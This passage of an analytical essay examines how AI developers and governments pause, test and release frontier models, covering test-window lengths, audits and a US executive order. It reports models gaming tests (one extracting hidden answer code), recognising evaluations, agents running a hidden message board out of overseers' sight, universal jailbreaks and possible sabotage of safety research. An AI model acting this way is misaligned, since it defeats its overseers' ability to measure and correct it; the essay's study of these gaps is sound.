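OpenAI soon had to apply its framework's undefined standard. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Read strictly, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development of a model that had reached that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.

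OpenAI could defend this under the framework, because the threshold was not yet confirmed and the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable controls. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same announcement, so a developer could meet this exit criterion on the day the hold begins.

OpenAI then took more substantial measures. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

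Some of the conditions for resuming work were specific enough for an auditor to check. Work that runs untrusted code needed stronger isolation, designed so that one compromised service could not open a path to the internet. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Many projects stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to the new environment. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it watched.

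The condition on the model's own behaviour was much vaguer. OpenAI now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, without saying how much stronger or how it would measure this. The largest run was waiting partly for such evidence.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it later released the model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* described its protections as significantly strengthened. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that limits on Astra's hacking abilities would also block some legitimate defensive work.

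At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond to it. The reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

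The veto makes a hold easier to keep in place, because one unconvinced reviewer is enough. But the reviewers are OpenAI executives, and a reviewer under commercial pressure would have no fixed standard to rely on. OpenAI has begun to address the reviewers' lack of independence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, OpenAI let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, start assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

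The second problem reappeared on 30 November, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for industry-wide safety standards. Developers would have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help determine when a model had reached a threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass.

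Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a shared trigger would at least make every developer stop and answer the same question at the same point. But like OpenAI's own framework, the proposal uses a measurement to decide when a hold starts but only a qualitative standard to decide when it ends.

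### A higher bar for restarting

One way to fill the gap is to set two thresholds, one for pausing and a more demanding one for resuming. The governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. They put safety precautions in place and resume only when they reach the second threshold.

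An example with invented numbers shows why the two should differ. Suppose a company pauses a model that seriously circumvents its safeguards in more than 1 in 100 long sessions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100, this chance falls below 5% after 299 sessions, so the company could restart after 299 clean sessions and be fairly confident that the rate was below the trigger.

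However, a model that failed once in 100 sessions would pass that test about 5% of the time. If the company tried ten slightly different versions with the same failure rate, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck. If the restart bar is 1 failure in 1,000 sessions, the company needs 2,995 clean sessions, and a model that fails once in 100 would almost never pass.

A developer could still meet the higher bar by running easy sessions or by counting fewer failures as serious. It could also discard a bad batch of results and start again, unless the rule requires it to register every batch in advance. Alaga and Schuett's scheme does not specify how much safety is adequate for each dangerous capability. Someone still has to choose the 1 in 1,000 figure, but outsiders can object to it once a company has published it.

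### How far an auditor can see

A company's number is of little use if outsiders cannot verify it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how one system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
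| AAL-2 | What the risks are across the company, with more inside access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | What the risks are across all relevant systems and processes, taking few assumptions on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's restart, as the company described it, would not qualify for any of these levels, because nobody outside the company reviewed the evidence. A stricter rule could require an AAL-2 audit to confirm the result before staff got the model back. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their key assumptions stop being true. If this applied to a hold, a substantially changed model would need a new audit.

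The levels measure how reliable a finding is, so even an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a monitor misses half of all serious failures. A rule therefore also needs a pass mark. Without one, a developer could ask the auditor to verify something true but unimportant, such as that the monitor was switched on in every session. The developer could also look for an auditor known to be lenient, especially if it is paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, and they want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They list the risk that auditing becomes a checkbox exercise among the most urgent problems to solve.

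### Counting what nobody has tested

Both the pass mark and the audit depend on which situations the company tests. Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars track this with a coverage map, and Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* recommends the same method for AI. Foretellix makes testing tools for self-driving cars, so it has a commercial interest in the method, but the method is well established in the chip and self-driving industries.

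Engineers first list the dimensions along which situations vary. For a car, these might be the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. For an AI model, they might be the kind of task, who gave the instruction and how the model should respond. Each combination of values is a bucket, and the map records which buckets the engineers have tested and which of those the system passed. With 10 kinds of task, 4 sources of instructions and 5 kinds of situation, there are 200 buckets. A company that has tested 180 of them has 90% coverage and can list the 20 it has not tested.

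The failure that put the model's work on a public site shows how this could help. The user had told the model to post its results in one place, but the task's instructions said to post them elsewhere. OpenAI's rules already ranked the user's instructions higher. Judging from public information, Foretellix thinks OpenAI had marked this kind of conflict as something to test but never tested it. On a coverage map, it would have appeared as an empty bucket.

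Foretellix also recommends testing the model in a sandbox with its monitor off, then the monitor alone, then both together, because a good monitor can otherwise hide that the model is getting worse. The replay OpenAI described tested how the monitor did on known failures. The recommendation also covers the settings in which a company trains and evaluates its models, including the kind where the Hugging Face break-in happened.

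The company can inflate its coverage by merging the 200 buckets into 20 broad ones, which lets it reach 100% with 20 tests. It can also run only one session per bucket, but a single session has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 sessions. Foretellix suggests no minimum figure. A coverage map also includes only the dimensions that someone has thought of. OpenAI's agents ran a hidden message board for months without the company noticing, which Foretellix attributes to the lack of a check for communication between agents. It recommends adding a new dimension to the map after many such incidents, and keeping the people and models that do the checking as independent as possible from those that built the system.

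A criterion that used all three ideas would require a lot of testing time for a model that works for hours or days at a time. Fifty buckets with 299 clean sessions each would need almost 15,000 sessions, so a company would probably have to reserve the full standard for the most dangerous buckets. Limited internal use could supply some of the evidence. If 100 employees each ran three monitored sessions a day, they would complete 2,995 in about ten days. OpenAI could have restored limited access on roughly the terms it chose and published the number of clean sessions it would require before letting anyone else use the model.

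## How long outside testers get before a release

A standard that requires thousands of clean sessions can be met only if testers have time to run them. Developers do most pre-release testing themselves, but they also invite outside organisations to test their models, usually for between a few days and a few weeks. If a completion gate requires only that outsiders test the model, three days of testing satisfies it as fully as three weeks.

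### Days of access and days of work

Published figures mix two measures, the time testers have access to a model and the time they spend testing it. CAISI, for example, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week in November 2025, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. CAISI may have spent the other days preparing tests and analysing results, but the "one week" figure alone doesn't show this.

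miclchen has compiled the durations that developers and testers have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's report on GPT-5 confirm the figures for those two models. The table adds two releases from mid-2026. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model and release | Tester | Access before release | Testing work |
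|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Within those 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Under a week |
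| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Not stated | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Sessions over several days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Preliminary tests only |
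| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated |

METR's longest access was to GPT-5. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before its release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The two figures for o3, 15 working days and three weeks, probably agree.

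The table covers only tests that somebody chose to describe, so it may not be typical. Outside testing of some earlier models lasted much longer. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before launch. However, these periods cover whole programmes, and OpenAI did not say how long any individual tester had access.

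The descriptions of outside testing for the two newest models in the table omit how long it lasted. METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, but gave no dates. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reproduced AISI's account of its tests, which included simulated attacks on computer networks. AISI gave a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for each attempt, but no number of days. Readers therefore cannot compare either test with a minimum set in days.

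### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour, received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, eight weekdays after the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

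Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic published a summary, which Apollo helped write, warning readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

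Apollo lacked both time and tests that the model could not recognise. If it had already had such tests, a week might have been enough, but it needed to invent them and did not have time to do so before the release date. Nobody knows whether 20 business days would have been enough.

AISI did reach findings about the same model in three working days. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. However, when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5.

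AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. AISI had also tried only a limited number of scenarios. Apollo often saw the model mention being tested and AISI rarely did, probably because they used different scenarios. A few days with one set of tests can mislead testers even about something as simple as how often a model makes such remarks.

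*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated Apollo's withdrawal as a minor procedural matter rather than a cause for alarm. Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal and called the engagement inconclusive, but released the model without Apollo's assessment. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might well lead to the wrong decision on a later one.

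A more thorough outside review came after the release. Anthropic had committed to a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and planned to publish it shortly after launch. METR (2026) had access to an unredacted copy of the version dated 11 February and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model went on sale. Anthropic had sent METR a revised version of the report in the meantime. To use the review in its release decision, Anthropic would have had to start the work earlier or hold the model for longer.

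### Tests that count without settling much

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, under "Third party assessments", Anthropic reported that CAISI and AISI had independently assessed the model for catastrophic risks, including misalignment. This was true, and Anthropic would have met a requirement for outside testing. AISI's statement about its three days of testing, with its list of limitations, appears elsewhere in the document, so a regulator who read only that section would not learn how long the testers had or how much they were unsure of.

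An outside test can also end without its main measurement. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, for example. The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

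| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. A rule that required only a completed outside evaluation would have allowed the release.

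METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post, because the post drew on confidential information. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for company secrets, and METR reported that it had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

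Developers can also change a product after outside testers have tested it. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so it could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the weakness. To close this gap, a rule would have to require a test result for the version that the developer releases.

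### The floor of 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter in the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes an evaluation period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says a similar amount of time is often necessary for the stages of evaluating a substantially novel system.

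METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks by leaving out whole subjects, including alignment, misuse and biological weapons. It ran the model on about 170 tasks and checked its apparent successes for cheating. It also read many of the failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint to see whether the model or the task was at fault. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR then compared scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, but technical problems prevented it from running them all on the same tasks. Finally, it projected future progress and considered what the results implied for risk.

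As another rough comparison, METR published its review of the sabotage report 21 weekdays after the date on the version it covered, although it may have seen drafts earlier. Both cases make 20 look like a plausible minimum for a serious study of one or two kinds of risk, but neither shows that it is the right number.

Most of the tests in the table fell far short of that minimum. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the minimum. Only METR's access to GPT-5 reached 20 weekdays, and METR reported three weeks of work, or about 15 weekdays. Other testers may have had longer with models for which nobody has published test durations.

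The 20 days in Appendix 3.4 cover model evaluations in general, which complicates the comparison. The requirement to use independent external evaluators is in Appendix 3.5, which has two exemptions, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer can go without them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

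The similarity exemption makes sense for a small update to a model that outsiders have studied thoroughly. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and models with similar scores may behave differently when they have the chance to break a rule. The exemption for missing evaluators is easier to use if a developer can wait until shortly before testing to look for them, because few qualified teams can start at a week's notice.

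Even developers without an exemption are not strictly bound by the 20-day minimum. *European Union Publishes Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that is not meant to create new obligations. Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. A developer can also argue that its case is an exception, because the Code describes 20 days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

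The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Its powers from that date include requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while the rules applied but before the Commission could penalise anyone for breaking them. The Commission can now ask a developer why outside testers had only three days, which puts some pressure on developers that rely on the Code. Anthropic, for example, uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the Code's requirements.

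### Whether more time finds more

The length of a test matters only if longer tests find more. Attempts to defeat safeguards provide some evidence, because testers often report their hours:

| Model | Testers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for hacking requests |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outsiders in a reward programme | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
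| Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | One task completed, with a method unlikely to work on others |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours | No task completed |

Across different models and teams, testing hours predict results poorly. AISI also made progress against Fable 5 in its brief first round, so testers' skill probably matters as much as the hours they get.

The two results for Claude Opus 5 are easier to compare because both firms attacked the same safeguards with the same example tasks. Suppose that testers find a particular weakness once in 100 hours on average, as Trajectory Labs did, and that every hour offers the same chance of success. The probability of finding it within h hours is then 1 − e^(−h/100), or about 15% for 16 hours. Even if the two teams were equally good, 10a Labs would be expected to find nothing in that time, so its result is weak evidence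 that the safeguards were sound.

The same formula shows what a rule set in days leaves open. With eight-hour days, the chance of finding that weakness is:

| Team | Working days | Total hours | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 3 | 24 | 21% |
| One tester | 20 | 160 | 80% |
| Five testers | 3 | 120 | 70% |
| Five testers | 20 | 800 | Over 99% |

Five people working for three days do nearly as well as one person working for 20. A developer could therefore meet a 20-day minimum with a single tester, so a rule would need to specify hours of expert work as well as days. But this comparison assumes that the method can find the weakness. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, more hours of the same test may reveal nothing, which is why Apollo wanted new experiments.

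The length of each trial can also affect what testers learn about a model's abilities. ExploitGym, a set of 869 real software vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 5 came close to Claude Mythos 5 when each attempt had two hours, but thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when attempts had six hours. Testers who stopped at two hours would have underestimated the gap between the models, and probably the danger of the stronger one.

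An Anthropic trial with biology experts suggests a similar effect for people. The experts wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with help from a model, and graders counted the critical failures in each protocol. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 failures as an important warning sign.

| Model | Time allowed | Mean score | Mean critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
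| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results follow the number of days, even though Claude Opus 4.6 was newer than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged that different conditions might explain some of the differences. Three results from three different models aren't enough to separate the effect of time from the effect of the model. Still, Anthropic cited the trial when it reported that Opus 4.6 had been slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and the participants' lost day could account for that. The broader conclusion is safer, because even the best group had about three times as many failures as the warning level.

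Extra time brings diminishing returns. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt at a task, its highest budget at the time. The model generally used them productively, but the gains were modest beyond five million. If this is typical, testers would learn more from trying new kinds of task than from letting each attempt run much longer.

Another month before a release would not help outside testers answer some questions unless they also got deeper access. METR worries that future models may appear to behave better because training has taught them to evade monitoring. It thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

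### Ways to get more from a short window

Automated testing can fit many more tests into the same number of days than human testing can. Anthropic had AI auditors conduct about 2,400 investigations of Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour and about 3,200 of Opus 5's. In one experiment with Opus 4.6, 20 auditors worked in parallel, another model read their findings and proposed 20 new lines of enquiry, and a new group of auditors pursued them. About 50 rounds produced roughly 1,000 audits, which found specific faults, such as the model explaining how to make illegal drugs when the request used molecular formulas.

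However, the auditors are AI models too, and a developer short of time may rely on the model it is testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this caused a significant problem, but it warned that teams under such pressure "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A misaligned model could then tamper with the tests meant to catch it. In ExploitGym, each model also judged whether its own attacks used the intended flaw, although the researchers had checked this method against examples reviewed by experts.

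METR saves time by asking the developer for information it would otherwise have to find out itself. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. A false statement could have made the result wrong, however carefully METR ran its tests.

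METR also used that evaluation to project that OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and argued that anything below 20 hours would not be enough for the most serious risks it was considering. A forecast like this could spare testers from starting again with every model, as long as progress stays within the projected range. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by its usual method was about 11 hours, which is within the projection. But the alternative estimates of 71 and more than 270 hours are far above it, so the result does not confirm that the forecast held.

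When time is short, testers also have to choose what to leave out. The UK AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, the French AI evaluation institute, advises them to first work out which decision their results will inform. For a release decision, this would favour tests that could change the developer's mind over tests that confirm what it already knows.

Testers can also do the slow work between releases. Before testing Claude Opus 5 in mid-2026, AISI had developed new methods, partly with Anthropic, for making its scenarios realistic. In 9.8% of ordinary trials, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. But when AISI asked it to tell a test from a real conversation, it was right 95% of the time, so the problem that had stopped Apollo remained. Five months of research between the two models had improved the tests but not solved this problem, and a longer wait before either release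 probably would not have solved it either.

METR has begun to separate some of its work from release dates. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes how developers could give METR evidence about their internal use of AI, including incident records and whether agents could get away with serious harm. METR ran one round of risk assessments in February and March 2026 and another from August to October, both longer than any test in the table of access windows. It still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A longer assessment lets METR study the monitoring and training that a short test of a finished model cannot cover, but it may finish after the developer has released the model.

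## The US government's 30-day review window

Developers decide which outsiders test their models before release and for how long. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which would make the federal government a regular pre-release tester. News reports usually describe the order as giving officials 30 days with a model before the public gets it, but its wording is looser than that.

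### What the order provides

The part of the order on reviewing AI models concerns only hacking. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the order. The order names no role for CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models.

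In the same 60 days the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in training is covered and, if so, give the government access to it. The developer and the government would choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to help strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's access would last "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners".

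The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving the NSA two days. The window ends when partners get the model, on a date the developer chooses, and the order sets no interval between that date and public release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes 30 days of exclusive government access, to give officials time to find and address vulnerabilities before public release. Officials may have intended that, but a developer could follow the text and give them much less time.

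The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, but nobody decides whether it is fit to release, and the developer has no duty to fix what the reviewers find. The table compares the order with a 30-day time gate and with a rule that requires the model to pass review, for a developer that hands over a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30.

| What the reviewers do | Executive Order 14409 | 30-day time gate | Required pass |
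|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on day 6 and find nothing serious | Release when the developer likes | Release on day 30 | Release on day 6 |
| Find a serious flaw on day 25 | Release when the developer likes | Release on day 30 | No release until the developer fixes it |
| Have not finished by day 30 | Release when the developer likes | Release on day 30 | No release until they finish |

The order therefore lets the developer release the model by default once the review deadline passes. The deadline is weak because the developer can also release the model earlier. The review may still be useful. If the NSA learns that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, it can warn the operators, and the developer will probably want to know too. Trump also set up a clearinghouse in the same order to coordinate software patches. But these benefits depend on the developer choosing to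 take part and on everyone acting quickly.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though officials keep whatever powers other laws give them. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose review ran to day 45 could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

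The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction". Sanders was right about the text, but events within two weeks gave some support to Thierer's view.

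### How 90 days became 30

The draft order that the White House shelved in May gave the government access for up to 90 days, rather than 30. That was almost the only substantive difference between the draft and the order Trump signed in June. Both versions included the ban on licensing and the phrase about trusted partners.

Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May. Fortune (2026) reported that he called off the ceremony while technology executives were already travelling to it. The length of the review had been in dispute. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version allowed up to 90 days, while some of the companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump said the order could have been a "blocker" when the United States was leading China. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg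 and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI.

Twelve days later, Trump signed the 30-day version. WIRED reports that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with the Treasury secretary and the National Cyber Director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that it could not postpone an order forever because their models would only get more powerful.

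| Length | Who proposed it | Reported reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | The administration's May draft | None in the draft |
| 14 days, as an example | Some AI companies | None beyond a preference for a shorter review |
| Up to 30 days | The signed order | Companies would accept it, and it would not delay their releases |

The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026), which went through the seven-page draft, observed that 90 days would have given the NSA and CISA substantial time to look for weaknesses. That supports a long review, but it would justify 60 or 120 days equally well. The objections to 90 days were mostly about speed. According to WIRED, AI companies and Sacks told the White House that it was too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported one safety objection, that a developer might not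 be able to share a model with allied countries for their own tests while the US government had it.

Sacks gave the clearest reason for 30 days, welcoming the change because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases" (post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). WIRED's sources say Trump approved the order because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

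Nobody in these accounts argued for a particular review length by estimating how long it takes to test a model for dangerous hacking skills. The White House still had good reason to ask what companies would accept, because a voluntary review protects nobody if no developer joins. But a 30-day limit chosen this way is not evidence of how much testing is enough.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 weekdays. That happens to be close to the EU code's 20 business days, which do refer to testing. However, the EU figure is a minimum and the US figure is a maximum, so if both applied to the same review, the developer would have only about a day of leeway.

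### What each number would have cost

Sacks's claim depends on what developers already do in the weeks before a release. If a developer has a nearly finished model D days before its planned release and gives that version to the government for W days, the release slips by W − D days when W is greater than D, and not at all otherwise. The dates on which outside testers received two earlier models give a rough estimate of D. METR had GPT-5 for 28 days before release, and Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before release.

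| Government window | Delay to a release like GPT-5's | Delay to a release like Claude Opus 4.6's |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 2 days |
| 30 days | 2 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 62 days | 78 days |

On these figures, Sacks was about right for a developer that works like OpenAI did in 2025 and wrong for one that works like Anthropic did in February 2026. The second developer could avoid the 18-day delay by handing over an earlier checkpoint or by giving the government only 12 days, which the order allows. Reviewers would then have either a less finished model or less time. The 14-day window that some companies preferred would have delayed neither developer much, but it is about half the European minimum.

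The 90-day proposal also looks long compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and, as Axios reported, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. It released Claude Opus 5 in between, so its new models came out an average of 42 days apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, so these two companies alone released four models, an average of 28 days apart.

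A review longer than the gap between releases would delay each model without making releases less frequent. If every model waited 90 days, new ones would still arrive every 42 days, each 90 days later than it otherwise would. But by the time a model reached customers, its developer would have two newer ones in review, and the developer's staff might already be using both. The AI Futures Project worries about this gap between internal and public models.

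A longer window would also give reviewers more models to test at once. If a developer releases a new model every 28 days, a 90-day review means about three of its models are under test at any time (90/28 ≈ 3.2), a 30-day review about one, and a 14-day review one for half of the time. Other developers' models would add to these numbers. Unless the agencies hire more reviewers, models would spend much of the extra time waiting in a queue.

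### Two holds outside the window

Within a month of the order, the administration intervened in the release of two models, but neither intervention involved the 30-day review window.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

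The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* reported that officials were concerned about an alleged way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It had made a similar argument to justify releasing Fable 5 despite the AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak.

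The administration partly relaxed the restriction on 26 June, when it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Users got the models back on 1 July. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

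Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI, however, described the arrangement as a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The public record doesn't settle whether officials chose the partners or OpenAI only gave them the names, which would be a smaller concession.

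OpenAI complied but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them, including people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company described the preview as a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

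| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the hold | Export controls | Request |
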